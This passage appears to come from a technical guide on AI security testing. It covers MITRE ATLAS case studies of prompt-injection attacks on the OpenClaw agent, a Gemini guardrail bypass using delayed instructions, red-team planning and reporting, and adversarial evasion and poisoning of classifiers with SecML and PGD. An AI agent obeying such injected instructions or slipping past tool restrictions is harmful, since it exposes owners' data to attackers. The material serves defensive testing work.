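| The agent reads the instruction as it uses the skill | Execution | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Guardrails; restrict tool use on untrusted data |
| The agent runs a command that contacts O'Reilly's server | Execution | AI Agent Tool Invocation | Restrict tool use on untrusted data |
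| The agent sends the owner's data to the attacker (not carried out) | Exfiltration | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Human approval of actions; guardrails; restrict tool use on untrusted data |

Breaking the attack into steps like this shows several places where the defender can stop it. A guardrail, a filter on what goes into or comes out of the model, might miss the hidden instruction, but the attack still fails if the agent needs approval before it runs a command. The mitigation in the third row is less certain than it looks because it depends on the software treating the skill as untrusted, even though the owner chose to install it.

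The published figures for this attack differ widely. MITRE's report mentions more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, in a sentence about registry flaws that could create false trust in a skill. The database entry gives a figure of 16 users who downloaded and ran the skill in the first eight hours. The larger figure was probably what the registry's counter displayed after O'Reilly had manipulated it. The smaller figure is the better measure of how many people were exposed, and the gap shows that a download count is poor evidence that a skill is safe.

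### Chokepoints and missing defences

MITRE drew the four attacks as one graph and found that the recurring techniques were prompt injection (direct and indirect), use of the agent's own tools, and changes to the agent's configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, refers to "chokepoint techniques that adversaries rely on". The idea is that if many attack paths depend on one technique, a good defence against it blocks them all.

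That is a sensible way to set priorities, but four attacks are very little evidence about what adversaries rely on. Three parties, all researchers looking for something new to show, carried them out within ten days. The graph shows which techniques worked for them, but not how often criminals use the same ones. The report's suggestion that maturity can stand in for real-world likelihood has the same problem. Prompt injection also isn't part of every attack path, since DepthFirst succeeded without it.

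The defences were also incomplete at the time. The report lists the mitigation as "Still Under Investigation" for malicious links, escape from the container, and changes to the agent's configuration, one of the techniques MITRE had singled out as common. Those three techniques make up most of the DepthFirst attack, so an owner who consulted ATLAS about it in February would have found a good description but almost no advice. The CVE entry was more useful to such an owner because it linked the flaw to particular versions of OpenClaw. ATLAS did suggest guardrails and limits on tools against HiddenLayer's attack.

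MITRE says that it discovered seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw". It is hard to tell which seven, because the report's table mixes new techniques with older ones. At least five of its entries, including Modify AI Agent Configuration and Data from AI Services, were already in the September 2025 release. The word "unique" is also odd, because the methods should work on any agent with similar tools, and MITRE says in the same paragraph that all the techniques had been demonstrated or used elsewhere. The four case studies, added to the database on 6 February, are more clearly new.

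The report describes a design weakness that a tester could look for in other agents. OpenClaw stored all its memories in the same way, whether the text came from its owner, a skill or a web page, and none of them expired. An instruction that the agent picked up from a web page on Monday could therefore influence what it did on Friday. ATLAS has a mitigation for this, Memory Hardening, which MITRE expanded in July 2026. Developers who follow it record the source of each memory, keep earlier versions known to be good, and quarantine suspicious entries.

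### Releases and emulation tools

MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, and the OpenClaw report was the first in a planned series of rapid responses. Cunningham and Dotter also describe the ATLAS Knowledge Graph, which lets users explore and query the links between techniques, cases and mitigations. In May 2026 they said the graph would supply the information for a planned AI agent. MITRE's *ATLAS* page on GitHub now includes that agent, which answers questions about the framework.

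Software that carries out the attacks is less developed. Cunningham and Dotter report that the project has produced guidance for adversary emulation against AI systems, and code for a first scenario, prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. The code consists of playbooks for Ansible, a program that sets up computers from written instructions, and testers can choose which model to put behind the chatbot. In May 2026 MITRE was still planning to publish this code and to add new plugins to Caldera, its software for automating adversary emulation. CyberDefenders mentions an existing companion tool, the Arsenal plugin, but testers who want to repeat the OpenClaw attacks probably won't find them ready to run.

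### Planning and reporting a test with ATLAS

Since July 2026, ATLAS has included its own instructions for testers under the mitigation "AI Red Team". Testers are to simulate realistic adversaries attacking the whole system, including its permissions, infrastructure and the people who work with it, which is close to what "red team" means in cybersecurity.

Planning includes rules of engagement, as in a penetration test. Testers also draw a diagram of the system that shows where data enters and where the trust boundaries are. They then write a threat model that describes the adversary, look in ATLAS for techniques that adversary could use, and rank them by likelihood and severity.

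OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a draft that the project's community maintains, is an example of the first part of this work. It lists the components in scope, including the agent, the gateway, the connections to chat apps and the skill registry. Each of the four attacks in MITRE's report went through at least one of these. A threat model that covered only the language model would have left out the gateway and therefore the entire DepthFirst attack.

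A tester examining a customer service agent like Zenity's can use the ATLAS matrix to plan the tests. Under AI Model Access, the tester notes that an outsider can only send emails and perhaps read the replies. Under AI Attack Staging, the tester considers whether an attacker could rent the same product and practise on it, which is likely if the agent runs on a commercial platform. Under Discovery, the tester plans to check whether the agent will list its tools when asked. Persistence matters only if the agent has a memory. Under Exfiltration, the tester identifies the tools that can send data out. In an hour, the tester can produce a list of tests they might not have thought of alone and a list of techniques that do not apply, with reasons.

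During the test, the team records what it did and how the system responded. Afterwards it has to clean up, which includes removing any persistent instructions left in an agent. ATLAS describes these, but network testers have not traditionally had to remove them. The report should cover unsuccessful attacks as well as successful ones. Each finding should carry its ATLAS technique number, such as AML.T0051.001 for indirect prompt injection, so that readers can look up the technique and next year's testers can find the entry again, even if they work for another company.

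ATLAS leaves the tester to decide what counts as a successful attack. The instructions are to "define success criteria" and choose metrics, both for the model's task and for the wider operation, but they supply neither. If two teams try the same injection on the same agent and it drafts an email to the attacker but does not send it, one team might report a successful attack and the other a failed one, both under the same technique number.

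### Coverage and depth

Security teams often present their work with ATT&CK as a heat map, a copy of the matrix in which they colour the techniques they can detect or have tested. They can do the same with ATLAS, using MITRE's web app for annotating the matrix. A mostly green map reassures managers, but the colours don't show how much work went into detecting or testing each technique.

MITRE's own Center for Threat-Informed Defense made this criticism of ATT&CK maps in 2026. One case study examined 144 detection rules for Windows and concluded that the techniques attached to the rules do not show how deep or how good the detection is. Another compared detection rules with the behaviour of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China, and found that high coverage of techniques can hide gaps. An attacker can usually carry out one technique in several ways. A rule that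 catches one of them is enough to colour the technique's square on the map, even if it misses the rest or raises constant false alarms. The Center therefore proposes also measuring how many of these ways the rules cover and how well each rule works.

These studies are about detection, but the argument also applies to testing, probably more strongly when the target is a language model. There may be a dozen known ways to steal stored passwords from a Windows machine, but nobody can list all the ways to word a prompt injection. Microsoft fixed the problem Zenity found, and ATLAS records that Zenity's prompts no longer work but that others might.

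An attack on Google's Gemini assistant shows how a technique can still work after a tester has seen it blocked. Google had barred Gemini from using sensitive tools in the same conversation turn as it read untrusted text, which is a form of the restriction that ATLAS recommends. A tester who planted an instruction in a document and saw the tool call fail could have marked the technique as tested and blocked. The researcher who runs the blog Embrace the Red got around the restriction by planting an instruction that told Gemini to wait until the next turn, when the restriction no longer applied.

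The number of attempts matters too. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate still reasonably compatible with n failures, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). After one failed attempt this rate is 95%, so the tester has learned almost nothing. After 20 it is about 14%, and after 300 about 1%. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who can send a thousand emails would still expect about ten successes. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the attacker will use the same kinds of attempt as the tester. The Gemini attack worked because it was of a different kind.

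A useful report describes what the tester did, as well as giving a technique number and a verdict. "Indirect prompt injection: tested, no finding" could describe five minutes' work or a month's. A better entry might read "AML.T0051.001: 300 attempts with 12 instructions, by email and shared document, including delayed instructions; tester could read the replies; no tool calls." From this entry, the system's owner can tell that nobody tested injection through the calendar.

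## Measuring an image classifier's robustness with SecML

ATLAS does not include a measure of success. Researchers usually measure a classifier's robustness by letting an attacker change each input slightly and counting how many inputs the model still labels correctly. SecML, an open-source Python library from the University of Cagliari and the company Pluribus One, is one of the attack libraries that automate this. Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2019) presented the library in *secml*, where they demonstrated an attack that made an image classifier label a race car as a tiger.

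### Evasion as an optimisation problem

In an evasion attack, the attacker has to choose a change δ to an input x. In 2012 and 2013 Battista Biggio, one of SecML's developers, and other researchers wrote this choice as a constrained optimisation problem, which is a search for the best value within stated limits:

minimise ℓ(x + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

The function ℓ is the attacker's loss, which falls as the model's answer gets closer to what the attacker wants. In an untargeted attack, where any wrong label will do, ℓ can be the model's training loss with its sign reversed. In a targeted attack, where the attacker wants one particular label, ℓ can be the training loss computed as though that label were correct.

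The limit on ‖δ‖ is the perturbation budget, and the limit on x + δ, called a box constraint, keeps the input valid. Image software often stores each colour value as a number between 0 and 1, so every value in x + δ must stay in that range.

The size ‖δ‖ depends on the choice of norm. The L∞ ("L-infinity") norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, three for each pixel. An attacker with an L2 budget of 1.87 could change every value by about 0.0048, little more than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The attacker could instead turn a single pixel from black to white, a change of length √3 ≈ 1.73. An L∞ budget of 0.0048 allows the first change but not the second. A robustness figure therefore means little unless the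 tester states both the norm and the budget.

### Projected gradient descent, line by line

Attackers commonly search for δ with projected gradient descent (PGD). With an L∞ budget, it works like this:

1. Set δ to 0.
2. Compute g, the gradient of ℓ at x + δ.
3. Subtract α × sign(g) from δ.
4. Cut any entry of δ above ε back to ε, and raise any entry below −ε to −ε.
5. Move any entry of x + δ outside the range 0 to 1 to the nearer end of that range.
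6. Return to line 2, or stop after a set number of steps and output x + δ.

The gradient in line 2 measures how fast the loss changes as each input value changes. In training, developers use gradients to adjust the parameters, whereas the attacker uses them to adjust the input. In line 3, sign(g) is +1 or −1 for each value with a nonzero gradient, so each of those values moves by α, the step size, in the direction that lowers the loss. Line 4 is the projection, and line 5 enforces the box constraint. Line 5 cannot push δ over the budget, because x is already valid and the correction only makes entries of δ smaller. For an L2 budget, a common version divides g by its length in line 3 and scales δ down to length ε in line 4 if it is longer.

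Suppose a classifier takes two input values and computes the score f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, assigning label A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. The input x = (0.6, 0.4) has a score of 0.3 and is correctly labelled A. The attacker wants B, so ℓ can be f, whose gradient is (2, −1) everywhere. Each step therefore lowers x₁ and raises x₂. With α = 0.04, ε = 0.11 and no box constraint, the input moves to (0.56, 0.44) and then (0.52, 0.48), and the score falls to 0.18 and then 0.06. The next step would reach (0.48, 0.52), but this changes each value by 0.12, which exceeds ε. The projection moves the input back to (0.49, 0.51), where the score is −0.03 and the label is B.

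For this classifier, the attacker could have calculated the smallest change directly instead of searching for it. Changing both values by ε lowers the score by at most 2ε + ε = 3ε, so an L∞ change just over 0.3 / 3 = 0.1 flips the label. With the L2 norm, the distance to the decision boundary is the score divided by the length of the gradient, 0.3 / √5 ≈ 0.134, and the shortest route changes x₁ by −0.12 and x₂ by +0.06. In a deep network, the gradient differs from one point to the next, which is why PGD takes many small steps. Even then, it isn't guaranteed to find the best δ. An attack may fail only because the search got stuck or the attack code was faulty.

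SecML includes a faster variant of PGD that searches along each gradient direction for a good step length before it computes another gradient. SecML's tutorial *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning* compares the two on a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier trained to leave as wide a gap as possible between its boundary and the training examples on either side. Plain PGD evaluated the gradient 40 times to fool the SVM on one input, while the variant evaluated it 7 times.

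### Smallest changes and the security evaluation curve

PGD is a fixed-budget attack. The tester chooses ε, and the attack tries to increase the model's loss as much as possible within that limit. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest δ that changes the label. One such attack, DDN (Decoupled Direction and Norm), adjusts ε at each step, reducing it by, for example, 5% when the current input fools the model and increasing it by 5% when it doesn't.

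A minimum-norm attack stops close to the boundary, which is a drawback for an attacker who practises on a copy of the model. An email that only just fools a copy of a spam filter may fail against the original, whose boundary is slightly different. Biggio's course slides, *Evasion Attacks* (2022), describe the early gradient attack as "maximum-confidence evasion", in which the attacker uses the budget to get well past the boundary.

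Testers need more than one input, and preferably more than one budget, to describe a model's robustness. Suppose the two-value classifier labels four inputs correctly, with margins (scores in favour of the right label) of 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2. Dividing each margin by 3 shows that the inputs reach the boundary at L∞ changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Robust accuracy at a given budget is the share of inputs that the model still labels correctly whatever change the attacker makes within that budget.

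| Budget ε | Margins of the inputs that flip | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | none | 100% |
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 0.3, 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.35 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 25% |
| 0.45 | all four | 0% |

The security evaluation curve plots these figures against ε. It starts at the model's ordinary accuracy, where ε is 0, and shows how much accuracy falls with each increase in the attacker's budget.

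A single point on the curve can mislead a buyer who is comparing models. For example, a second classifier might get all four inputs right until the perturbation reaches 0.22, then get all four wrong. At a budget of 0.15 it would score 100% and the original 75%, but at 0.25 it would score 0% and the original 50%. Which classifier is more robust depends on how large a change the attacker can make.

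A tester can draw the whole curve from one run of a minimum-norm attack by counting, for each budget, the inputs whose smallest successful change exceeds that budget. The tester has to run a fixed-budget attack again for each point. SecML's CSecEval class automates these repeated runs. It takes an attack, the parameter that represents the attacker's power, and a list of values for that parameter. The SVM tutorial uses budgets from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

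Those budgets are very large for the tutorial's data, which is three clusters of points with both features scaled from 0 to 1. A change of 0.4, the budget in the tutorial's single attack, can move a point most of the way to another cluster, where the new label is arguably right. If ε is large enough to change the correct label, "robust accuracy" can count correct predictions as errors. For photographs, testers usually keep ε so small that a person would hardly notice the change, although a real attacker might not care whether anyone notices.

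### A race car classified as a tiger

In their demonstration, Melis and colleagues attacked ResNet-18, a neural network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. They tried three ways of making it label one photograph of a race car as "tiger", with 50 iterations each.

They took the Carlini-Wagner attack from another library, CleverHans. The attack minimises the squared L2 size of δ plus c times a penalty, with no fixed limit on the size of δ. The penalty falls as the score for "tiger" rises above the other labels' scores, until the lead reaches a value κ. Testers who want the smallest change set κ near zero. Melis and colleagues set it to a million, far beyond any lead they could expect, so the attack kept optimising for higher confidence. With c = 0.4, the resulting change had an L2 size of 1.87.

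They then ran SecML's own PGD with the same size as its budget, so that the two altered photographs would be comparable.

The last attack, also PGD, could change only the licence plate. The code, in SecML's *Evasion Attacks on ImageNet (Computer Vision)*, enforces this with the box constraint, setting the lower and upper bounds of each colour value outside the plate to its original value. The plate is a rectangle of 70 by 20 pixels, less than 3% of the image, and inside it the attack may use any valid colour. The code also specifies an L2 budget of 5,000, but this cannot limit the attack, because even changing all 4,200 values in the rectangle from 0 to 1 would give an L2 distance of only about 65.

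All three attacks succeeded. Melis and colleagues plotted the loss at each iteration and the network's confidence in "race car" and "tiger". Such plots help a tester configure an attack. A loss that is still falling at iteration 50 suggests that more iterations would help, and one that jumps up and down suggests that the steps are too large. Because they rescaled each loss to run from 0 to 1, the plot can show that an attack has levelled off but not which attack reached the lowest loss. The confidence plot shows that an attack has worked when the line for "tiger" rises above the line for "race car".

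They also used integrated gradients, a method for estimating how much each pixel contributed to a label. It starts from a baseline image, often black, and moves in a straight line to the real image. Along the way, it averages the gradient of the "tiger" score for each colour value, then multiplies that average by the value's change from the baseline to the real image. The contributions add up to the difference in score between the two images. SecML's code approximates the average with 750 points along the line.

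For the licence-plate attack, the most influential pixels were around the plate, and Melis and colleagues suggest that this can reveal a possible manipulation. This is encouraging, but they show it only for the attack confined to one small area. The other two attacks could change pixels anywhere in the picture, and the influence of those changes would probably be harder to spot. Someone would also have to doubt the label enough to ask for an explanation.

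The demonstration shows that the software works, but it uses one photograph and full access to the network, so it doesn't provide an estimate of how often ResNet-18 would fail.

### Poisoning and models other than neural networks

*secml* (Pintor, Demetrio et al., 2022), a later paper on the library, describes its main modules. The "ml" module contains the classifiers, "adv" the attacks and the security evaluation, "optim" the algorithms that search for δ, and "explanation" contains methods such as integrated gradients. Because the library keeps the problem separate from the search algorithm, a tester can replace a gradient-based search with one that uses only the model's outputs, and so go from a white-box to a black-box test without rewriting the attack.

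SecML also works with scikit-learn, a popular Python library of older classifiers, including SVMs and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The developers worked out the gradients for some of these classifiers by hand. SecML can also compute gradients through a chain of steps, such as rescaling the data and then classifying it. A random forest's output changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. This leaves PGD with no direction to follow, so random forests need a different approach.

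Many security products classify things other than pictures. In *secml-malware*, Demetrio and Biggio (2021) extended SecML to classifiers that detect malicious Windows programs. An attacker can change any pixel and still have a picture, but changing the wrong byte of a program may stop it from running, so the tester has to restrict the attack to changes that leave the program working. They call this "pentesting" in their title, and they were integrating the tool into Counterfit, which they describe as Microsoft's machine-learning pentesting tool. Their work covers one step of a conventional penetration test, getting a file past a detector.

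Poisoning is a harder optimisation problem than evasion. The attacker adds an example to the training data and wants the finished model to do badly on clean data, but the model's parameters depend on the added example. The problem therefore has two levels:

maximise, over the added example, the loss on clean data of the model that results from training on the original data plus that example

In SecML's *Poisoning Attacks against Machine Learning models*, adding 20 points to a training set of 100, each with two features, lowered an SVM's accuracy from 94% to 88%. The effect was much larger in SecML's *Evasion and Poisoning Attacks on MNIST dataset*, where an SVM was trained on 100 images to distinguish handwritten fives from nines. Adding 15 images lowered its accuracy from 93.6% to 50.4%, about as good as guessing. Each image has 784 pixel values to manipulate, which probably explains much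 of the difference. In the same tutorial, an evasion attack with perturbations limited to an L2 norm of 2.5 lowered accuracy on 25 test images from 100% to 12%.

Both poisoning results depend on a powerful attacker who knows the training data and contributes 13% to 17% of the final set without anyone checking it. An attacker could do this to a small model that learns from users' reports, but it would be much harder with a large model, where the same share could mean millions of examples.

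### SecML-Torch in 2026

The original SecML library is labelled alpha software for Python 3.6 to 3.8, versions that no longer get security updates. Its connection to CleverHans doesn't work on 3.8, so repeating the Carlini-Wagner attack on the race car with the original code requires Python 3.6 or 3.7.

Its successor, SecML-Torch, is for models written in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, and PyPI's *SecML-Torch Library* page offers version 1.4. SecML-Torch implements three evasion attacks itself, PGD, DDN and FMN (Fast Minimum-Norm), which like DDN looks for the smallest change. For other evasion attacks, it calls two outside libraries, Foolbox and Adversarial Library. It also has two training-time attacks, one that inserts a backdoor and one that flips the labels of some training examples. Its feature list does not include the scikit-learn classifiers, so testers examining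 an SVM may still need the original SecML.

A basic test takes about ten lines of Python. In the example on the project's home page, the user sets an L2 budget of 0.4 and 100 steps of size 0.01, runs PGD on a set of test inputs and computes accuracy on the results.

According to SecML-Torch's *secmlt.adv.evasion package* reference, PGD uses Foolbox's code by default, but FMN and DDN use SecML-Torch's own. Two testers who both report "PGD" may therefore have run different programs, so a report should name the implementation and its version.

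The library can also combine attacks into an ensemble, which takes the worst result for each input. Suppose one attack fools the model on inputs 1 and 2 of four, and another on inputs 2 and 3. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but together they fool the model on three inputs, so the ensemble gives 25%. The lower figure is closer to the model's true robustness, because a real attacker would use whichever method worked. Trackers record what happens during an attack, much as the loss plots did for the race car. Users can view these records in TensorBoard, a program for monitoring training.

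SecML-Torch's *Adversarial Patch Attacks* repeats the licence-plate idea on a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. This attack is untargeted, and it reduces accuracy from 1.000 to 0.000. The test set is one photograph of a sports car, so the three decimal places suggest more precision than the result has.

The settings also show that an attack may not use its full stated budget. The tutorial sets an L∞ budget of 0.8 but takes only 10 steps of size 0.01, so in standard L∞ PGD no colour value can move by more than 0.1. The attack succeeded anyway, so the mistake is harmless here. If it had failed, a tester could have reported that the model withstood changes of up to 0.8 when the attack had made no change larger than 0.1.

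### ART, Foolbox and CleverHans

The best-known alternative to SecML is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which began at IBM. It covers evasion, poisoning, model extraction and attacks that infer information about the training data, and it supports most machine learning frameworks. Foolbox and CleverHans mainly provide evasion attacks on neural networks. CleverHans began as a way for researchers to compare models on the same attacks.

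*AdvSecureNet* (2024), a paper on a competing toolkit, lists 60 attacks in ART, 39 in SecML, 31 in Foolbox and 8 in CleverHans. The figure for SecML is the sum of the last two, so it seems to include the attacks SecML borrows from them but not its own. Even accurate counts are a poor guide to how many weaknesses a toolkit can find, because ten variants of one attack may find fewer than two attacks that work differently.

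| Library | Attacks and models | Latest known release or code change |
|---|---|---|
| ART | Evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference; most frameworks | Version 1.20.1, July 2025 |
| Foolbox | Evasion; PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX | Version 3.3.4, March 2024 |
| CleverHans | Evasion; PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX | Code change, April 2024 |
| SecML | Evasion and poisoning; scikit-learn and PyTorch | Code change, January 2025 |
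| SecML-Torch | Evasion, backdoors and label flips; PyTorch | Version 1.4, more attacks in progress |

Cankurt's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)* gives the date for ART, and PyUp, which tracks Python packages, gives the one for Foolbox. Ecosyste.ms' *JOSS* page still listed that version of Foolbox as the latest in June 2026. An old library can still run a sound attack, since the mathematics of PGD hasn't changed, but its maintainers may no longer fix bugs or keep it compatible with new versions of PyTorch. SecML-Torch shares some of this risk because it uses Foolbox.

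In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) surveyed 11 libraries for security, privacy and fairness and judged ART the most comprehensive for security. They found none that lets users test how a defence against one risk affects the others. Adversarial training, for example, can make a model more vulnerable to privacy attacks. A developer who checks only robust accuracy would see the improvement but miss the added privacy risk. The paper's library, AMULET, is meant to make such tests possible.

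### What a penetration tester would find missing

A SecML user chooses the norm, the budget, the valid range, the target label and the search settings. SecML returns the altered inputs, the model's labels and scores for them, and the final value of the attacker's loss. These results are enough to compute robust accuracy, but a penetration tester's client would also want to know who could carry out the attack and what harm it would do.

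**Access** is the most obvious gap. In the race-car demonstration, the attacker had the network's parameters and could edit the photograph after SecML's code had shrunk and cropped it, just before it entered the network. Someone who can only upload a photograph needs a change that survives the shrinking and cropping, and someone who prints a false licence plate needs one that also works at different distances, at different angles and in different lighting. SecML-Torch lets users average the gradient over random changes of this kind, which makes a printed attack more likely to work, but the tester has to know which changes to include. The Chinese tax fraudsters who hijacked a camera feed were closer to the attacker in the demonstration.

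SecML records one part of the attacker's effort, the number of times the attack evaluates the model or its gradient. On a downloaded model, the difference between 7 and 40 gradient evaluations hardly matters. On a commercial service that charges for each query and blocks suspicious accounts, the number of queries could determine whether an attack is practical. The tester has to find out the price and the limits, then set a query budget as well as a perturbation budget.

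The **context** of the model includes everything that happens to an input before and after classification. Even preparing the image is easy to get wrong. The SecML-Torch patch tutorial uses a network trained on ImageNet but rescales colours with constants normally used for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images. The older race-car tutorial uses the ImageNet constants. The difference is small, but it makes the attacked model slightly different from the one people would deploy. Before attacking the wrapped model, a tester should check that it gives the same answers as the live system on ordinary inputs. After classification, a second check may catch the error, or a person may review it.

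Robust accuracy also gives every error the same weight, whatever its consequence. Labelling a race car "tiger" in a photo album does little harm, but a similar error at a security gate could let in an intruder. Because robust accuracy is an average, it also hides the fact that some inputs are easier to attack than others. At a budget of 0.15, the two-value classifier has a robust accuracy of 75%, but an attacker who may submit any of the four inputs will choose the one with a margin of 0.3 and succeed every time. The average is more informative when attackers can't choose their input, as when each of them has to get past a camera with their own face.

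The security evaluation curve lets a tester measure partial improvement, which a penetration test usually does not. After retraining the model, the tester can compute new attacks, redraw the curve and see whether an attacker now needs to change the image more.

ART itself has had a conventional software vulnerability. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* entry describes an error in the ART component that runs robustness tests on Kubeflow, a system for managing machine learning jobs. In versions up to 1.20.1, the component loads model files unsafely, so an attacker who supplies a malicious file can run code on the machine doing the test. Measuring robust accuracy would not reveal this error, but a penetration tester might well find it by asking where the model files come from and who can replace them.

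## Seven defences tested again: how attack tools report false robustness

A high robust accuracy can mean that a model resists attack or that the attack was badly run, and a tester cannot tell which from the number alone. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) used SecML to repeat the published tests of seven defences for image classifiers. With the original attacks, robust accuracy ranged from 32% to 95%. After they corrected the attacks, robust accuracy was 9% or lower for every defence.

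Pintor and colleagues picked these defences because other researchers had already shown that most of the original tests were wrong. One exception, deep neural rejection, came from members of their own group, and nobody had broken it before. A sample chosen this way can show how large the errors get, but not how common they are. Pintor and colleagues also cite a study that found faulty tests behind 13 defences, all published after researchers had issued guidelines for avoiding such faults.

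With the two-value classifier from the SecML examples, stopping an attack one step early can make a vulnerable input look robust. The input (0.6, 0.4) has a score of 0.3, so an L∞ change just over 0.1 can flip its label. Suppose a tester allows a budget of 0.15 but runs PGD for only two steps of 0.04. The score falls to 0.18 and then to 0.06, the label stays the same, and the tester records the input as robust. A third step would have lowered the score to −0.06 and flipped the label. On all four inputs in that example, the two-step attack gives a robust accuracy of 100% at this budget, when the true figure is 75%.

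Pintor and colleagues trace false robustness to six faults, including stopping the attack too early. For each fault, they propose a fix and an indicator, a check that software can run on the attack itself.

### Gradients that lead nowhere

Defensive distillation trains a network to score its top label far above the others. Software computes the usual training loss by first turning these scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If the top label leads by 200, for example, the runner-up's probability is about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient then becomes zero too, which gives PGD no direction to move the image. The defence's original robust accuracy of 95% therefore probably reflected little more than its accuracy on unaltered images.

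The indicator for **unusable gradients** checks whether the gradient is zero or whether computing it causes an error. For distillation, Pintor and colleagues fixed the attack by computing the loss from the raw scores instead of the softmax output, and robust accuracy fell to 1%. Other defences contain a component with no usable gradient, such as a step that rounds numbers. Testers can attack these with BPDA (Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation), which runs the real component to compute the model's answer but computes the gradient as if the component returned its input unchanged.

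Two of the other defences produce **random or noisy gradients**, which exist but don't point in a useful direction. One applies a random geometric transformation to each image before classifying it. The other, k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer, so the scores can jump between nearly identical images. A step that lowers the loss under one transformation or at one point may raise it under the next transformation or at a nearby point.

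To detect this, the tester compares the loss L₀ at the image with the losses L₁ to L₁₀₀ at 100 random points very close to it:

V = min(average of |L₀ − Lᵢ| / |L₀|, 1)

A V of 10% or more triggers a warning. V averaged 41% for k-WTA and reached its maximum of 100% for the random transformations, but was about 3% or less for the other models in the comparison.

The fix is called expectation over transformation (EoT). The tester averages the loss over many random versions of the image, which cancels much of the noise, and follows the gradient of the average. For k-WTA, Pintor and colleagues averaged over 2,000 noisy copies at each step, so even a 50-step attack would need 100,000 evaluations per image. EoT, more steps and a correction to the attack code together lowered robust accuracy from 67% to 9%. Some warnings remained after these changes, so the true figure may be even lower.

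### Successes thrown away and attacks cut short

The attack code needed correcting because it could discard images that fooled the model. PGD can cross the decision boundary at step 20 and cross back by step 50, particularly when the gradient is noisy. A real attacker would keep the image from step 20. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in four popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the image from the last step whether or not it fooled the model.

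Their indicator checks whether the attack produced a successful image at any step that the software then failed to return. This happened for 23% of the images in the k-WTA test and 33% in the test of random transformations. The fix is to return the best image found during the attack.

The original attack on ensemble diversity failed mainly because it took **too few steps**. This defence combines several networks trained to differ from one another, so that an image that fools one is less likely to fool the rest. The attack was allowed to change each colour value by up to 0.031, but it took only ten steps of 0.003. Starting from the original image, it could change a value by at most 0.030, so it could not reach the limit, let alone search along it. With 100 steps, robust accuracy fell from 48% to 0%.

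The indicator for this fault tracks the lowest loss found so far and measures how much of its total fall came in the last ten steps. A share of 1% or more suggests that the attack was still making progress. Any ten-step attack that makes progress triggers the warning, because its last ten steps are the whole attack. In the two-step attack on the two-value classifier, half of the fall came in the final step. If the tester continued, the input would reach the edge of the budget at step four, with a score of −0.15, and further steps would change nothing.

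Ten steps look very few by current standards. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) describe thousands of steps per image as the recommended best practice. Running that many steps takes a lot of computing, so they propose a way to end some attacks early.

### Attacks on the wrong model and dead ends

Testers sometimes attack a simplified copy, or surrogate, because they cannot compute gradients through the real system. One of the seven defences compresses each image as a JPEG file before classifying it. In the original test, the researchers removed the compression, attacked the network without it and then sent the altered images through the full system. They also used DeepFool, a minimum-norm attack, which changes each image just enough to fool the copy, so the images often fail to fool the full system.

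The indicator for **attacking the wrong surrogate** measures the share of images that fool the copy but not the real system, which was 78% here. Pintor and colleagues used BPDA to put the compression back into the attack and PGD to push the images well past the boundary. Robust accuracy fell from 74% to 1%. This is an adaptive attack because it is tailored to a particular defence. Designing one requires understanding how the defence works, and Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that this fix is hard to automate.

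An attack can also get stuck in a **bad local minimum**, a point where the loss is flat or where every small change to the image makes it worse. To check for this, the tester removes the perturbation budget, which limits how much the attack can change the image. The attack can then turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat, so a wrong label is certainly possible, and an attack that still fails is stuck.

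Deep neural rejection has a "reject" label for suspicious images. In its original test, the attack sometimes got stuck in a region where the model rejected everything. Pintor and colleagues gave the attack more steps and a loss that kept it away from the "reject" label, which lowered robust accuracy from 75% to 3%.

That test shared another problem with the test of "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", a defence that uses several detectors to recognise adversarial images. Pintor and colleagues tested one of these detectors. The original attacks on both defences moved the image by a multiple of the raw gradient, whereas PGD normally uses only the gradient's sign. If an entry of the gradient is 10⁻⁶ and the step size is 0.01, each step changes that colour value by 10⁻⁸, and 50 such steps achieve practically nothing. Using the sign instead and doubling the number of steps to 100 reduced the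 detector's robust accuracy from 77% to 1%.

### The seven results, and two automated attacks

Pintor and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with two losses. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, depends on softmax. DLR (difference of logits ratio) uses the raw scores and divides one difference between them by another. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent on 100 test images.

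| Defence | Main faults in the original test | Original | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Zero gradients | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| k-WTA | Noisy gradients, discarded successes | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Random transformations | Random gradients, discarded successes | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Ensemble diversity | Too few steps | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
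| One detector | Steps far too small | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
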